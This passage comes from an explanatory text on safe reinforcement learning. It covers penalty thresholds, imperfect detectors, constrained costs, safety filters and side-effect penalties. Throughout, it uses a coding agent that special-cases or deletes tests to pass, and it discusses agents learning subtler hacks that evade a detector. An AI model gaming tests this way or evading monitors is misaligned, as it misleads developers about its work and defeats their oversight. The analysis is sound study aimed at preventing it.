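Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out how large $p$ has to be. They define a safe set of all states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop in time is already outside this set, even though it hasn't crashed yet. They prove that if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold $p^*$, every optimal policy stays in the safe set and earns the most reward possible without ever failing.

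When time runs in discrete steps, this threshold is enough:

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the longest time that can pass between leaving the safe set and failing, and $R_U$ is the highest reward per step during that time. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the safe set, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for one that leads into it, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any safe state. The bracket compares the most an agent could gain on the way to failure with the least it can expect from staying safe. Dividing by $\gamma^T$ offsets discounting, because the penalty may arrive $T$ steps after the mistake.

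The required penalty therefore grows exponentially with the delay. If one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first. This is a reason to penalise steps as well as results. A developer who penalises the coding agent for deleting tests can use a smaller penalty than one who waits for the broken program to fail in use. With MONA's one-step horizon, a penalty on the later failure would not affect whether the agent deletes the tests.

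Massiani and colleagues computed penalty thresholds for a simulated satellite with a small thruster, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor was 0.6, so a penalty ten steps away counts for about 0.6% of its size. When the satellite earned 1 for reaching its target orbit and 0 otherwise, any positive penalty was enough. Rewarding it for being near the right height whatever its speed raised the threshold to 111, because it could then earn reward even when it could no longer avoid failure. Subtracting reward for high speed and thruster use, which made some safe states unattractive, raised the threshold to 136.

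A penalty far above the threshold can make learning harder, even though in theory it does no harm. The theorem also has assumptions that a coding agent wouldn't meet. It covers deterministic environments in which failure follows within a bounded time, and it assumes exact values. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network estimates the values. The theorem further assumes that the designer has correctly specified which states count as failures.

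### When chance makes some failures unavoidable

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance and so aim for less. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. Their reward for entering such a state is

$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards. $D$ is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish from any state. $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely, from 0 for no effect to 1 for full control. They prove that with any reward below $\bar{R}$, every optimal policy is safe. Equally safe policies incur the same average penalty, so the task reward decides between them. This is tie-breaking with safety first and the outcome second.

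They illustrate the formula with a chain of four states in which each step has a reward of −1. The agent can reach an unsafe ending in one step or the goal in two. The goal is the better choice when the penalty for the unsafe ending exceeds 2, and the formula also gives 2, since $D = 2$ and $C = 1$.

The paper called its bound exact, but a smaller penalty can be enough. If each action in the chain goes wrong a quarter of the time, the formula gives a penalty of 4, while comparing the returns of the two policies shows that about 2.3 is enough. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) claim less on a later poster, also titled *ROSARL*. They give upper and lower bounds on the smallest sufficient penalty and prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on large problems.

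Their practical algorithm avoids the calculation by having the agent track the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and use the difference as the penalty (described in Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*). In the 2023 experiments, a simulated robot trained this way hit obstacles much less often than robots trained with three other methods, though it earned less reward. Two of those methods were supposed to keep collisions at zero but didn't. Their algorithm needs no hand-tuned penalty, but it still relies on a correct signal for every collision.

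### When the detector makes mistakes

The coding agent's developer has no such signal. On the hard bug, where repairs pass 80% of the time and special-casing always passes, any penalty $P$ above 0.2 is enough if a detector catches every special case. Now suppose the detector catches special-casing with probability $d$ and wrongly flags an honest repair with probability $f$. Repair is better when

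$$0.8 - fP > 1 - dP, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad P > \frac{0.2}{d - f}$$

as long as $d$ is greater than $f$. If it isn't, no penalty works, because raising $P$ costs repair at least as much as it costs special-casing.

| Special cases caught | Repairs wrongly flagged | Penalty must exceed | Value of repair at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.24 | 0.79 |
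| 30% | 10% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 15% | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 11% | 10% | 20 | −1.2 |
| 10% | 10% | No penalty works | |

Even a fairly poor detector can deter special-casing if the penalty is large. However, the last column shows a problem that doesn't arise in *Safe Value Functions*, where safe behaviour never incurs the penalty. Suppose the agent can also give up and report failure, which earns 0 and never triggers the detector. With the detector in the fifth row, any penalty large enough to deter special-casing also makes giving up better than attempting a repair. Repair is the best of the three options only if $f$ is less than 80% of $d$ and the penalty is below $0.8/f$.

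If the agent can't repair the bug, an honest report has a higher expected reward than special-casing when the penalty $P$ exceeds $1/d$, where $d$ is the fraction of special cases the detector catches. If the detector catches 90% of them, the penalty must exceed about 1.11. A tie-breaking reward could not make the honest report the better choice.

The calculation treats $d$ as fixed, but an agent can usually special-case in several ways. With $P = 1$, a crude version caught 90% of the time earns 0.1, while a subtle version caught 10% of the time earns 0.9, which is more than repair does. The developer therefore has to use the detection rate for the most evasive version the agent could learn. A rate measured before training will usually be too high. In the experiment with movable blocks, a detector that had caught every case of tampering failed against an agent trained to avoid its penalty.

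The same uncertainty applies to the Qwen coding agent. Its monitor penalised intermediate actions and made flagged passes rare, but without separate estimates of $d$ and $f$, we can't tell how much of the flagged behaviour became honest work and how much became harder to detect.

### A limit on average cost

Choosing a penalty means deciding how much outcome reward one violation is worth, which a developer may not know. A *constrained Markov decision process* lets the developer set a limit on violations instead. Each step has a cost as well as a reward. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the agent looks for the policy that solves

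$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \leq b$$

$J_R$ is the average total reward, $J_C$ is the average total cost and $b$ is the limit. The cost might be 1 for each collision or for submitting special-cased code.

To train such a policy, developers usually turn the limit back into a penalty whose size adjusts itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, writes this Lagrangian form as

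$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\; \big\{J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,[J_C(\pi) - b]\big\}$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such methods usually train one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost. Each action then gets credit for the reward it adds, minus $\lambda$ times the cost it adds, so the penalty applies to the step that caused the violation.

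Suppose the developer lets the coding agent special-case at most 5% of its submissions. On the hard bug, the best permitted policy special-cases exactly 5% of the time and passes

$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 1.0 = 81\%$$

of the tests. The limit therefore does more than tolerate rare violations. When violations pay, the optimal policy commits as many as the limit allows.

Under a limit on the average rate of violations, the best policy also commits them where they increase reward most. If 95 bugs out of 100 are easy to repair and 5 are impossible, the best policy within the limit repairs the 95 and special-cases the other 5. The average looks acceptable, but the agent never reports failure on the bugs where an honest report would have been most useful.

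No fixed penalty singles out the 5% policy. The agent gets the highest total by always special-casing when $\lambda$ is below 0.2 and by never special-casing when it is above 0.2. At 0.2 the two actions tie, and every mixture of them has the same total. Massiani and colleagues give a small example in which the only penalty that allows the correct mixture also allows an agent that always fails. They conclude that a penalty alone is a poor way to enforce a limit above zero, even though the theory guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists. In training, $\lambda$ may keep moving around 0.2 while the agent's behaviour swings back and forth.

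An exact solution has the highest outcome reward of any policy whose average cost is within the limit. A single run can still exceed the limit, as *Physical AI* stresses, and errors in estimating the costs can push even the average over it. The method also assumes that the cost function is correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model learns the cost of each step from preferences, and the agent keeps this learned cost within its limit. If the model gives special-casing a cost of zero, the agent can special-case every bug and still satisfy the constraint.

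### Costs for language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats each token as an action and argues that safe language has to satisfy constraints as well as earn reward. It builds on work showing how to learn such constraints from demonstrations, separately from the reward. In principle, a developer could then change the task without deciding again what counts as harm.

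*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) considers a stricter limit, which applies to each run instead of the average, and uses it to shorten models' chains of thought. Length is unusually easy to constrain because a program can count tokens without error. To limit special-casing in the same way, a developer would first need a detector that never missed a case.

*SafeDojo* (2026) adapts GRPO to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. It argues that, under a fixed penalty, a high-reward run can stay attractive even when it breaks the cost limit. It therefore normalises rewards and costs separately within each group of attempts, subtracts $\eta$ times the normalised cost from the normalised reward, and raises $\eta$ when the average cost exceeds the limit.

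The normalisation changes the effect of a given $\eta$. Suppose a coding agent makes ten attempts at the hard bug. Five are repairs, of which four pass, and five are special cases, which all pass. The standard deviation is 0.3 for the rewards and 0.5 for the costs, so the gap in average reward becomes $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$ and the gap in cost becomes $1/0.5 = 2$. Repair gets more credit than special-casing only if $\eta$ exceeds 0.33, compared with 0.2 without normalisation. If only a tenth of the attempts are special cases, typical standard deviations are 0.38 and 0.3, and the threshold falls to about 0.16. An $\eta$ fixed in advance could therefore be right early in training and wrong later, which is a good reason to let it adjust.

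### Removing actions instead of penalising them

A developer can also make the violation impossible. *Shielding* puts a program between the agent and its environment that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. For example, the coding agent might have no permission to change the test files. The reward for passing stays the same, so deleting tests would still increase the agent's reward, but the agent can't delete them.

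*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) studies safety filters. Unlike shields in the strict sense, these do this job without first simplifying the environment into a finite model. A perfect filter replaces an action only if that action could take the agent out of the safe set. The paper proves that an agent trained with such a filter never fails, even during training, and that its learning algorithm converges if it would have converged without the filter. It also proves that the best policy the agent can learn, run with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

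A filter that blocks unsafe actions gives a stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost, because the guarantee holds for every run. The filter may forbid the outcome-optimal policy, but it preserves optimality among the policies that remain. Even this can fail if the filter is too cautious and also forbids some safe actions.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting anything. One filter simulated the result of each action and allowed it only if the car could still come to a stop afterwards. With this filter, the car never hit anything in five training runs on each task. The other filter used a neural network's estimate of safety, and the car had some collisions, though fewer than with either unfiltered method. Cars trained with the filters earned at least as much reward as those trained without them.

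The car is a favourable test because stopping is always safe and a simulator can check whether the car can stop. Access to test files is similarly easy to control. Special-casing is much harder to block, since the agent writes special cases and repairs with the same command. A filter would have to judge the code, so it would have error rates like $d$ and $f$.

A filter that only blocks an attempt also lets the agent try again without penalty. Suppose the filter catches each special case with 90% probability, independently, and the agent can submit up to 20 times. The probability that at least one special case gets through is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, which is higher than the probability that a single repair passes. The developer would have to limit the number of attempts or penalise the blocked ones.

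Another reason to add a penalty is to help the agent learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examines filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many unsafe actions can have the same replacement, and they then all earn the same reward. The agent gets no direct signal that one unsafe action was worse than another, which can slow its learning. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to how much the filter changed the action.

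Without that penalty, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions because the filter makes them harmless, so it may be safe only with the filter in place. For example, a coding agent that has learned to request the deletion of tests may delete them if a developer later runs it with full permissions. For this reason, Oh and colleagues recommend deploying the agent with the same filter it had in training.

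Some methods called shields still leave some risk. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield for agents that must learn how their environment works. It keeps actions safe only on average, and the bound on cost during training depends on how accurately a learned network predicts future cost. Its guarantee is therefore closer to a cost limit than to the guarantee that Oh and colleagues prove.

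### Penalties for side effects

All these methods need someone to say in advance what counts as a violation. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a penalty for unnecessary damage that nobody had thought to list. In one of their examples, a robot crossing a room would save time by walking through a vase. Instead of marking broken vases as bad, they penalise the difference between the present state $s_{t+1}$ and some baseline state $s'_{t+1}$:

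$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

In this formula, $d$ is a measure of deviation instead of a detection rate, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes other people make, so it gains by preventing them. A coding agent, for example, might undo its colleagues' edits. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing all along, the agent may gain by undoing its own success. In one test environment, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have without the agent.

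Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by using as their baseline what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its *latest* step. Their preferred measure of deviation is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Breaking a hundred vases then draws a larger penalty than breaking one, which isn't true of a measure based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline.

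If only the agent's actions change the environment, doing nothing on the latest step would leave the previous state as it was, so the penalty compares each state with the one before it, as potential-based shaping does. Whether the penalty changes the best policy depends on how it treats gains and on what happens at the end of the episode. For example, suppose a coding agent deletes an unrelated file on step 3 of a 10-step task and may restore it on step 6. The table shows the total penalty with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, using the number of missing files as a simple measure of damage.

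| What the agent pays for | File stays deleted | File restored on step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing files, counted after every step | 8 | 3 |
| Changes in the number missing, with the final score reset to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Changes in the number missing, with no reset | 1 | 0 |
| Increases in the number missing only | 1 | 1 |

The second row is potential-based shaping. The agent loses 1 unit of reward when it deletes the file and gets it back at the end, so the penalty can't make it leave the file alone. Without the reset, the shaping amounts to a penalty on whatever damage remains in the final state, which gives the agent a reason to restore the file.

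The measure that Krakovna and colleagues prefer works like the last row, because it counts losses and ignores gains. The bicycle's reward counted gains and ignored losses, so the agent could collect reward by riding in circles. Under Krakovna and colleagues' measure, a round trip can lower the agent's total reward but never raise it. But once the agent has deleted the file, it gains nothing by restoring it. Penalising the agent after every step for each missing file does give it a reason to restore the file, but it also makes the total penalty for the deletion smaller if the agent waits until the last step.

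Krakovna and colleagues have no theorem comparable to the penalty thresholds, and they don't claim a complete solution. In small grid environments, their design avoided the bad incentives they had identified. The design assumes that the measure of deviation, the definition of doing nothing and the weight $\beta$ are well chosen. The weight has to be large enough to protect the vase but small enough to let a robot break eggs for an omelette. If deleting an unrelated file raises the coding agent's pass rate by 0.05, while deleting an obsolete one is essential to a repair worth 0.8, any $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.8 gives the right behaviour in both cases. If the unnecessary deletion is worth more to the agent than the necessary one, no single weight works, and the measure has to distinguish between the two files.
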